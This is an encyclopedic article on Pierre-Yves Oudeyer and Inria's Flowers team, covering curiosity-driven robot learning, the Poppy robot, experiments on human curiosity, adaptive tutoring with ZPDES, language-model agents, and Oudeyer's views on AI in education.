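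This is because each movement has 24 settings, while three numbers describe its result. Few combinations of settings carry the robot anywhere unusual, so random choice seldom finds them. Given a distant goal, SAGG-RIAC takes the settings of the earlier trial that came closest and varies them, making larger changes the farther that trial ended from the goal. The robot can therefore build on the rare trials that led somewhere without having to learn what most of the other combinations do.

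If this explanation is right, choosing goals should help less on a body with fewer joints, and it did. On simulated arms with 15 and 30 joints, the two programs that chose goals beat the two that chose movements. On an arm with 7 joints, random movements beat random goals for most of the run, partly because many of the goals were out of reach, and random goals caught up only at the end. SAGG-RIAC did best on all three arms. On the 15-joint arm, its lead over every other program was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002) after 200,000 small movements.

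These comparisons were all simulated. The physical test used an arm with 8 joints and cheap motors that added about 20 percent noise to each movement. The robot found the limits of its reach after 57 goals and then practised mostly within them, but Baranes and Oudeyer report no results for a rival method on the same arm.

The method also depends on a person to define the possible goals. An engineer chose either the hand's position or the robot's location on the ground as the goal space and set rough bounds on it. SAGG-RIAC still worked when that space was up to 100 times larger than the region the arm could reach, but random movement did better in even larger spaces. Baranes and Oudeyer acknowledged both limits and proposed that future robots find their own goal spaces, which is the harder problem in building a machine that develops as an infant does.

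The idea of practising with goals was not entirely theirs either. Matthias Rolf, Jochen Steil and Michael Gienger had published "goal babbling" in 2010, in which a robot arm worked through a preset grid of targets in a preset order. Other researchers had used progress in competence to select from a fixed list of skills. Baranes and Oudeyer combined the two in continuous spaces, where the robot invents its own targets. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), a later paper from the team, describes their algorithm as an early form of an approach that researchers later used for autotelic agents, artificial agents that generate and pursue their own goals.

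### Ergo-Robots and Poppy

Flowers and the University of Bordeaux built the Ergo-Robots, a group of curious robots, with the film director David Lynch for the exhibition *Mathematics: A Beautiful Elsewhere*. The Fondation Cartier, a museum of contemporary art in Paris, showed them from 21 October 2011 to 18 March 2012. Lynch designed the robots' heads and the egg-shaped structure that housed them, according to *Flowers*, the team's own account of its art projects.

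The installation combined Oudeyer's two earlier subjects. The robots explored the objects around them and the effect of their vocalizations on people, who answered with gestures. *Mathematics*, Fondation Cartier's exhibition text, explained that a new system of communication was supposed to organize itself out of this exchange, and presented the robots' stay as an experiment in itself. But because visitors came and went, it must have been hard to control what the robots learned from whom, and the installation is easier to defend as a public demonstration than as an experiment.

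Oudeyer's team did not launch Poppy until 2013, so the European Research Council (ERC) was probably wrong when it later described the Ergo-Robots as based on it. Matthieu Lapeyre developed Poppy for his doctorate under Oudeyer, working with Pierre Rouanet, a former doctoral student of Oudeyer's. They first wanted it for research on two-legged walking. The team's hypothesis, Oudeyer told the ERC, was that the body is an essential variable in how people acquire motor and social skills. To test this, a researcher has to change the body and keep everything else the same. Each new limb for a conventionally machined robot took a great deal of time and money, but researchers could redesign a Poppy part, print it and try it out.

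In one experiment, the team fitted Poppy with four different shapes of foot and compared how it moved during a step. The work took a couple of days and cost almost nothing. It helped show that the platform was useful, but it concerned the mechanics of a step, whereas Oudeyer wanted a changeable body for studying learning. The team combined Poppy with its research on learning in a 2016 demonstration at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where a Poppy robot explored and learned live while visitors guided it by hand.

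The team published Poppy's hardware designs and software for anyone to copy. The European Research Council and the team both call Poppy the first complete open-source 3D-printed humanoid. Because beginners could build and alter it cheaply, it spread well beyond research laboratories. According to Inria, by early 2017 more than 15 French lycées used Poppy robots, four dance companies had them in their shows, and the project's forum had over 600 members. For classrooms, the team added a smaller and cheaper robot arm, Poppy Ergo Jr. A French company, Generation Robots, sold the kits, and the name "Poppy" was trademarked in ten countries.

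Lapeyre and Rouanet founded Pollen Robotics in Bordeaux in 2016, and Inria also names Nicolas Rabault, a former Flowers engineer, as a co-founder. Pollen built Reachy, a humanoid robot for research and practical use. In April 2025 the American AI company Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of open AI models, bought Pollen for an undisclosed price. Fortune (2025) reported that Lapeyre, Rouanet and about 20 employees would join Hugging Face, and that Pollen had raised €2.5 million in venture capital. Hugging Face wanted to sell open-source robots, so it continued the approach that began with Poppy.

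### The people in the team

Inria recruited Manuel Lopes in 2010, and he became one of the team's main senior researchers. Much of his work concerned robots that learn from people who aren't engineers. In one of the team's studies on this subject, 14 participants taught a robot to assemble a small chair and a bench by demonstrating the task and then correcting the robot's plan on a screen. Combining the two methods was more precise than demonstration alone and more intuitive than using only the screen.

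Lopes and Oudeyer jointly supervised Jonathan Grizou, who extended the work to machines that learn a task when the meaning of the user's signals is not given in advance. A person who controls a device through recorded brain activity must normally complete a calibration session first, so that the software can learn which signals mean "right" and "wrong". Grizou's method worked out the task and the meaning of the signals at the same time, which it could do because only certain tasks were possible. In tests with eight users, it gave them usable control from the start. Grizou later led a group in Lee Cronin's chemistry laboratory in Glasgow.

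Clément Moulin-Frier, a postdoctoral researcher from 2012 to 2014, studied what prompts a learner to vocalize, a question the speech model had left open. With Oudeyer and the doctoral student Mai Nguyen, he gave a simulated infant a vocal tract, an ear and a drive for progress in competence. The learner first discovered how to produce voice, then varied unarticulated sounds, and then babbled in simple syllables. It turned to imitating the sounds of others only after that, when imitation had become the activity in which it improved fastest. Nobody had programmed this order, which resembles the one psychologists observe in infants, although the resemblance can't show that infants follow the same rule. Moulin-Frier moved to Cogitai, an American AI company, and later supervised further doctoral students with Oudeyer.

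Nguyen's thesis was on robots that choose what to learn, when to ask a teacher, and which teacher to ask. It led to a faculty post at an engineering school in Brest. Olivier Mangin, who wrote his thesis on how a learner can discover words and gestures together, went to Yale. Thomas Degris spent a postdoctoral year at Flowers and worked with researchers at University College London and Google DeepMind on deterministic policy gradients, an efficient way for a machine to learn continuous actions. He then joined DeepMind.

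The staff list for December 2016 in the Inria evaluation shows how much of the team consisted of people passing through.

| Role | Number |
|---|---|
| Researchers and faculty | 3 |
| Associate researcher (Lopes, by then a professor in Lisbon) | 1 |
| Research engineers | 5 |
| Doctoral students | 12 |
| Administrative assistant | 1 |

Filliat and three of the doctoral students (Craye, Yuxin Chen and Gennaro Raiola) belonged to ENSTA, and nearly everyone else to Inria. The three researchers were Oudeyer, Filliat and Anna-Lisa Vollmer, who was about to leave for Bielefeld. That left two senior researchers for twelve doctoral students, so continuity depended largely on Oudeyer and on shared tools such as Explauto, a free software library that Moulin-Frier, Rouanet and Oudeyer had written so that others could rerun the team's exploration experiments.

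Baranes, whose thesis produced the goal algorithm, is also a former member. According to Oudeyer's list of doctoral students, he studied curiosity in people at the neuroscientist Jacqueline Gottlieb's laboratory at Columbia University, then went to Google.

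## Experiments with people, language models, prizes and present role

Oudeyer worked with Jacqueline Gottlieb to test whether learning progress guides people as well as robots. Baranes had joined her laboratory at Columbia. In 2018 Oudeyer and Gottlieb published a review of the neuroscience of curiosity. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues reported an experiment in which adults could choose what to learn in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021).

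### What people choose to learn

The team recruited 400 people aged 19 to 71 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 382 of them. Everyone earned one dollar regardless of performance. In each round, a participant chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family and guessed which of two foods it liked. The correct answer appeared at once. The families differed in how hard they were to learn:

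- in the first, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined the food;
- in the second, they varied in two features, but only one mattered;
- in the third, the food depended on two features together;
- in the fourth, the program picked the food at random, so there was nothing to learn.

After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants had 250 rounds in which they could choose freely. Ten and colleagues told 196 of them to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

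| Family | Told to learn | No goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
| Two features, one irrelevant | 19% | 21% |
| Two features combined | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

People who were trying to learn spent more time on the unlearnable family than on any other. Oudeyer's curiosity algorithm was meant to prevent this mistake in robots. Even so, 88 of these 196 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who had no goal.

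To explain the choices, the team gave each family a utility that changed from round to round:

*U* = *w*₁ · (success rate) + *w*₂ · (learning progress).

The success rate covered the participant's last 15 guesses about that family, and learning progress was the difference between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The higher a family's utility, the more likely the model was to predict that the participant would choose it. Ten and colleagues fitted the two weights separately for each person, leaving out 17 people who had mastered nothing. They compared this model with simpler ones using AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The model with both terms had an average AIC of 492, against 693 for random choice. It was the best model for 71 percent of those told to learn and 74 percent of the others, with an AIC about 22 points lower on average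 than each person's next-best model.

Learning progress, along with how well people are doing, therefore helps to predict what most of them choose. This supports the word "monitor" in the paper's title, but it doesn't show that most people seek learning progress. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups and varied widely, so some participants must have moved away from families on which their results were improving.

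Among participants whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 percent mastered all three families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly pursued low success rates. But the team estimated the weights from the same choices that produced the learning. Someone who stays with the third family while getting better at it will both look driven by progress and master it, so the comparison can't show that following progress caused the better result.

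Poli, Meyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different task. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, they found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while making more progress there. How to define progress remains unsettled. *The Curious U*, a theoretical paper, points out that several calculations could count as learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, call for experiments to distinguish between them.

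In Agnès Vernet's interview *Mind of an AI* (2021), Oudeyer suggested that learning progress could also explain why people develop different interests. Someone who takes up an activity by chance gains skills that help them progress faster in similar activities, so they keep choosing those. He compared this process to a snowball.

### Choosing a pupil's next exercise

If people learn well by following their own progress, a program could estimate a pupil's progress and choose exercises accordingly. Benjamin Clément, Didier Roy, Oudeyer and Lopes developed an algorithm that does this, called ZPDES ("Zone of Proximal Development and Empirical Success"). Psychologists use "zone of proximal development" to mean tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. According to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), the algorithm needs very little information about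 the subject.

1. A teaching expert defines the exercises by type and difficulty, with rough rules about their order where necessary.
2. The program makes a few exercises available and changes this set as the pupil's success rate changes.
3. For each available exercise, it estimates how fast the pupil is improving.
4. It picks the next exercise at random, favouring those with the fastest improvement.

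The fourth step is a "multi-armed bandit" method, named after slot machines. It divides a limited number of tries among options whose rewards are unknown at the start, and here the reward is the pupil's progress.

Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, tested ZPDES with 265 children aged 7 and 8 in 24 classes around Bordeaux. Hélène Sauzéon, who belongs to both Flowers and a University of Bordeaux laboratory, supervised the study with Oudeyer. The children practised arithmetic on tablets by playing a customer or a shopkeeper and assembling sums of money from notes and coins. Children in the comparison groups followed a fixed sequence that the team had designed with an expert in mathematics teaching, and moved to the next type of exercise once they got three out of four right.

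The children had four sessions over two weeks, with a 20-point test at the start and end. Average scores rose from 6.74 to 9.38 for those using ZPDES and from 6.83 to 8.36 for those on the fixed sequence. The difference in gains, about one point, was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003).

Half of the groups could also choose which objects appeared in the exercises, a choice that didn't affect difficulty. It increased the gains with ZPDES and reduced them with the fixed sequence, though the evidence for this was borderline (*p* = 0.049). Clément and colleagues suggest that choosing objects distracts children when the exercises don't suit them.

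The paper's abstract also says that adding choice to ZPDES increased the children's motivation, but the results don't support this. On the motivation questionnaire, neither the algorithm nor the choice of objects had a significant effect. The children did report feeling better when they could choose, whichever algorithm they used.

Oudeyer states that educational software with the Flowers team's personalization algorithms is deployed in more than 70,000 French classrooms, and names two products, AdaptivMath and MIA Seconde. This figure doesn't measure how often pupils use the software or how much they learn from it, and the 2024 trial tested neither product. Oudeyer's slides *Intelligence artificielle, curiosité et éducation* describe him as scientific adviser to EvidenceB, an educational technology company that works with Flowers.

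Oudeyer told Vernet that Sauzéon's work had shown the system could also help children with developmental disorders such as autism.

### A national chair and a year in Montreal

Oudeyer's individual chair in artificial intelligence, DeepCuriosity, supported both this educational work and the team's research on machines. France's national research agency (ANR) provided €599,970 for 48 months from May 2020, according to its project record. Oudeyer dates the award to 2018, but the project number, ANR-19-CHIA-0004, suggests 2019.

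The chair's main aim was to extend goal exploration, which Flowers had developed on robots, to much larger and less tidy sets of goals. One result was IMAGINE, an agent that uses language to invent goals. A simulated companion describes what the agent has done, and the agent recombines the words into descriptions of things it has never seen happen. An agent that has heard about growing a plant and picking up a lion might try to grow a lion. The chair also covered the automated search for new patterns in bio-printed cells, aimed at making tissue for transplants.

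Oudeyer's stay at Microsoft Research in Montreal took place while he held the chair. RNSR, the national register, lists Sauzéon as head of Flowers for roughly the period of that stay, from 1 September 2021 to 1 August 2022. It lists no head after that date, but Oudeyer's own pages list him as head, and his biography dates his leadership from 2008 without mentioning a break.

### An agent that predicts its own progress

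In the 2021 interview, Oudeyer told Vernet that a machine without a body to interact with the world had no chance of interpreting sentences as people do. His team still used language models to study development, placing them in simulated environments where they could act and learn from the results.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, combined such an agent with learning progress. The Paris roboticist Olivier Sigaud co-authored the paper, as well as several of Oudeyer's earlier papers about autotelic agents.

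A program can measure progress on ten activities by trying each one repeatedly, but this is too slow for the tens of thousands of goals that a person can express in words. Earlier programs either tracked only the goals the agent had practised or relied on an expert to group similar goals. MAGELLAN learns which goals are similar, so practice on one also changes its estimates of progress on others like it.

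To do so, it passes the description of a goal *g* through a copy of the agent's language model. A small neural network then turns the model's internal representation of the goal into *C*(*g*), the estimated probability that the agent will succeed. The program trains both parts on the agent's recent successes and failures. It also stores earlier versions of the estimator, and calculates

progress(*g*) = |*C*(*g*) now − *C*(*g*) earlier|.

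If the estimated chance of success has gone from 0.2 to 0.6 (invented numbers), progress is 0.4. Progress is an absolute value, as in the goal algorithm for robot arms, so the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse. At first the agent chooses all its goals at random. The share chosen at random then falls to 20 percent, and the agent chooses the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

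Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. The agent can pick up objects and grow plants with water, herbivores with plants, and carnivores with herbivores. A goal combines an instruction with the objects present, and 80 percent of goals are impossible because something necessary is missing. Only 0.1 percent of goals, or about 25 of the 25,000 in the main experiment, involve growing a carnivore.

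After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach at least 90 percent success in all four categories of possible goals. A program that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores. On goals that were new to the agent, MAGELLAN's estimated probabilities were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the program that tracked goals separately.

A program with expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN and predicted slightly better, with an average error of 0.09. Its advantage is partly artificial because the experimenters put all the impossible goals in one group, which the program could quickly learn to ignore. MAGELLAN's contribution is that it came close without needing people to sort the goals, which would be impractical in a larger world. It is unknown whether MAGELLAN would work there. The language model had 248 million parameters,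 which is tiny by current standards, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing the findings to real-world settings.

### Whether a model keeps to its role

Another line of research at Flowers applied methods from psychology to language models. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues examined whether the values a model expresses change when the conversation turns to an unrelated subject. If they do, a questionnaire given in one setting reveals little about how the model will answer in another.

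The team told each of 21 models to play a character, either one of 60 from Tolkien's books or one of 50 real people. The model then exchanged a few messages with a second copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. Afterwards it answered a 40-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure ten values, such as tradition, power and benevolence. For each value, the researchers ranked the characters by their scores after one topic and after another, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the topic did not change the order.

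The steadiest model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.43 with the fictional characters and 0.50 with the real people. Kovač and colleagues compared these scores with figures from studies that had followed people for years, which were 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The comparison favours the models, because a chat about chess should change a person's values far less than years of growing up, but all the models still scored lower than the people in those studies. In longer conversations, Mixtral's score with the fictional characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, as the characters' values became more alike.

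Some models were much more consistent when they were not given a role. The team measured whether a model ranked the ten values in the same order when the topic changed, and Mixtral scored 0.84. The weakness was therefore mainly in keeping many characters distinct, which matters to researchers who use language models to simulate groups of people.

These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024. The Flowers team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* includes newer models, but it uses a different test in which each character has its own conversation, so its scores can be compared only with each other. Mixtral scores 0.28, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both score 0.81, which shows that the low scores of 2024 were not a fixed limit of language models. Newer models are not always steadier, as Llama 4 Scout scores only 0.50. The leaderboard includes no models from 2026 and none from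 OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it does not show how the leading models behave now.

### Views on generative AI and education

The instability of expressed values matters for Oudeyer's public arguments about AI, which focus on the culture these systems pass on. In *Generative AI as cultural transmission technology*, Oudeyer (2025) describes language models as "models of culture". The models compress the knowledge, norms and stereotypes in their training texts, along with the preferences of the people who score their answers, and spread these when people use the models.

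Oudeyer compares choosing training data to educating a person. States have long-established methods for deciding what children learn at school, whereas AI companies decide largely in private what their models learn. He considers this choice more political and cultural than technical. As a first step, he wants trusted outside institutions to be able to inspect the training data. He also warns that alignment, the training of models to follow chosen values, can serve a democracy as well as an organization that wants to control what people think.

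Oudeyer advises schools to teach all pupils how generative AI works, where it fails and how it affects society. He doesn't mean this as vocational training, and he wants teachers and parents to learn the same things. He also wants schools to train pupils to ask good questions and to judge what they know, skills that he links to curiosity.

He supports this with a study from Rania Abdelghani's thesis, which he supervised with Sauzéon. Seventy-two pupils from four French lower secondary schools used ChatGPT for science exercises. They chose an unsuitable question 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, and 79 percent asked only one question and accepted the answer. They solved 43 percent of the exercises. The study shows that these pupils used the tool badly, but not that the lessons Oudeyer recommends would help. On slides for a talk in October 2025, Oudeyer (2025) wrote that there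 were very few studies of how pupils use these tools and with what effect, and that overall "we don't know much".

Flowers has produced teaching materials, including the free video series *ChatGPT explained in 5 minutes*. Oudeyer and Didier Roy wrote *C'est (pas) moi, c'est l'IA* (2024), an illustrated book for readers aged 12 and over.

In *AI Acculturation for All*, Oudeyer (2026) compares AI to the invention of writing and concedes that no serious scientist had expected such rapid advances. He nevertheless questions the notion of "superintelligence" because it ranks machines and people on one scale. In his view, AI systems remain far from the intelligence of a cat or a bird, which adapt quickly to a changing environment using little energy. The risks he discusses are dependence on foreign technology, falling behind competitors who use AI, and above all "deskilling", the loss of abilities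 that people stop exercising. He advises readers to think for themselves before consulting an AI system, and then to question it as an investigative journalist would.

### Prizes

Oudeyer received his first prizes for his work on the origins of language and later ones for a wider range of research. He lists all the prizes below except the first two, which appear in the Collège de France's note on him.

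| Year | Distinction | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prize for research on the origins of language | *Le Monde* |
| 2005 | Prize for research on the origins of language | ASTI |
| 2012 | Best paper, with Clément Moulin-Frier | IEEE ICDL-EpiRob, a conference on developmental robotics |
| 2014 | Finalist, prize for popular science books | Prix Tangente |
| 2016 | Lifetime Achievement Award | Evolutionary Linguistics Association |
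| 2017 | Eleanor J. Gibson and James J. Gibson Lecturer | Cornell University |
| 2018 | Inria–Academy of Sciences prize, for younger researchers in computer science | Inria and the French Academy of Sciences |
| 2022 | Distinguished Speaker on developmental AI | IEEE Computational Intelligence Society |
| 2023 | Best paper | ALIFE, a conference on artificial life |

He was 38 when he received the lifetime achievement award.

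### Position in 2026

Oudeyer is a research director (DR1) at Inria and heads Flowers, which has more than 25 members. The University of Bordeaux has been one of the team's parent institutions since 2025, alongside Inria, according to RNSR.

Human curiosity remains central to his work. Oudeyer describes a new European project on how curiosity and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, develop together in adolescents. Flowers is working on it with neuroscience laboratories in Cardiff and Trier, using behavioural experiments and brain imaging. In 2026 Oudeyer released *Curiosity*, a review of what scientists know, the main open questions, and the implications for education and AI.
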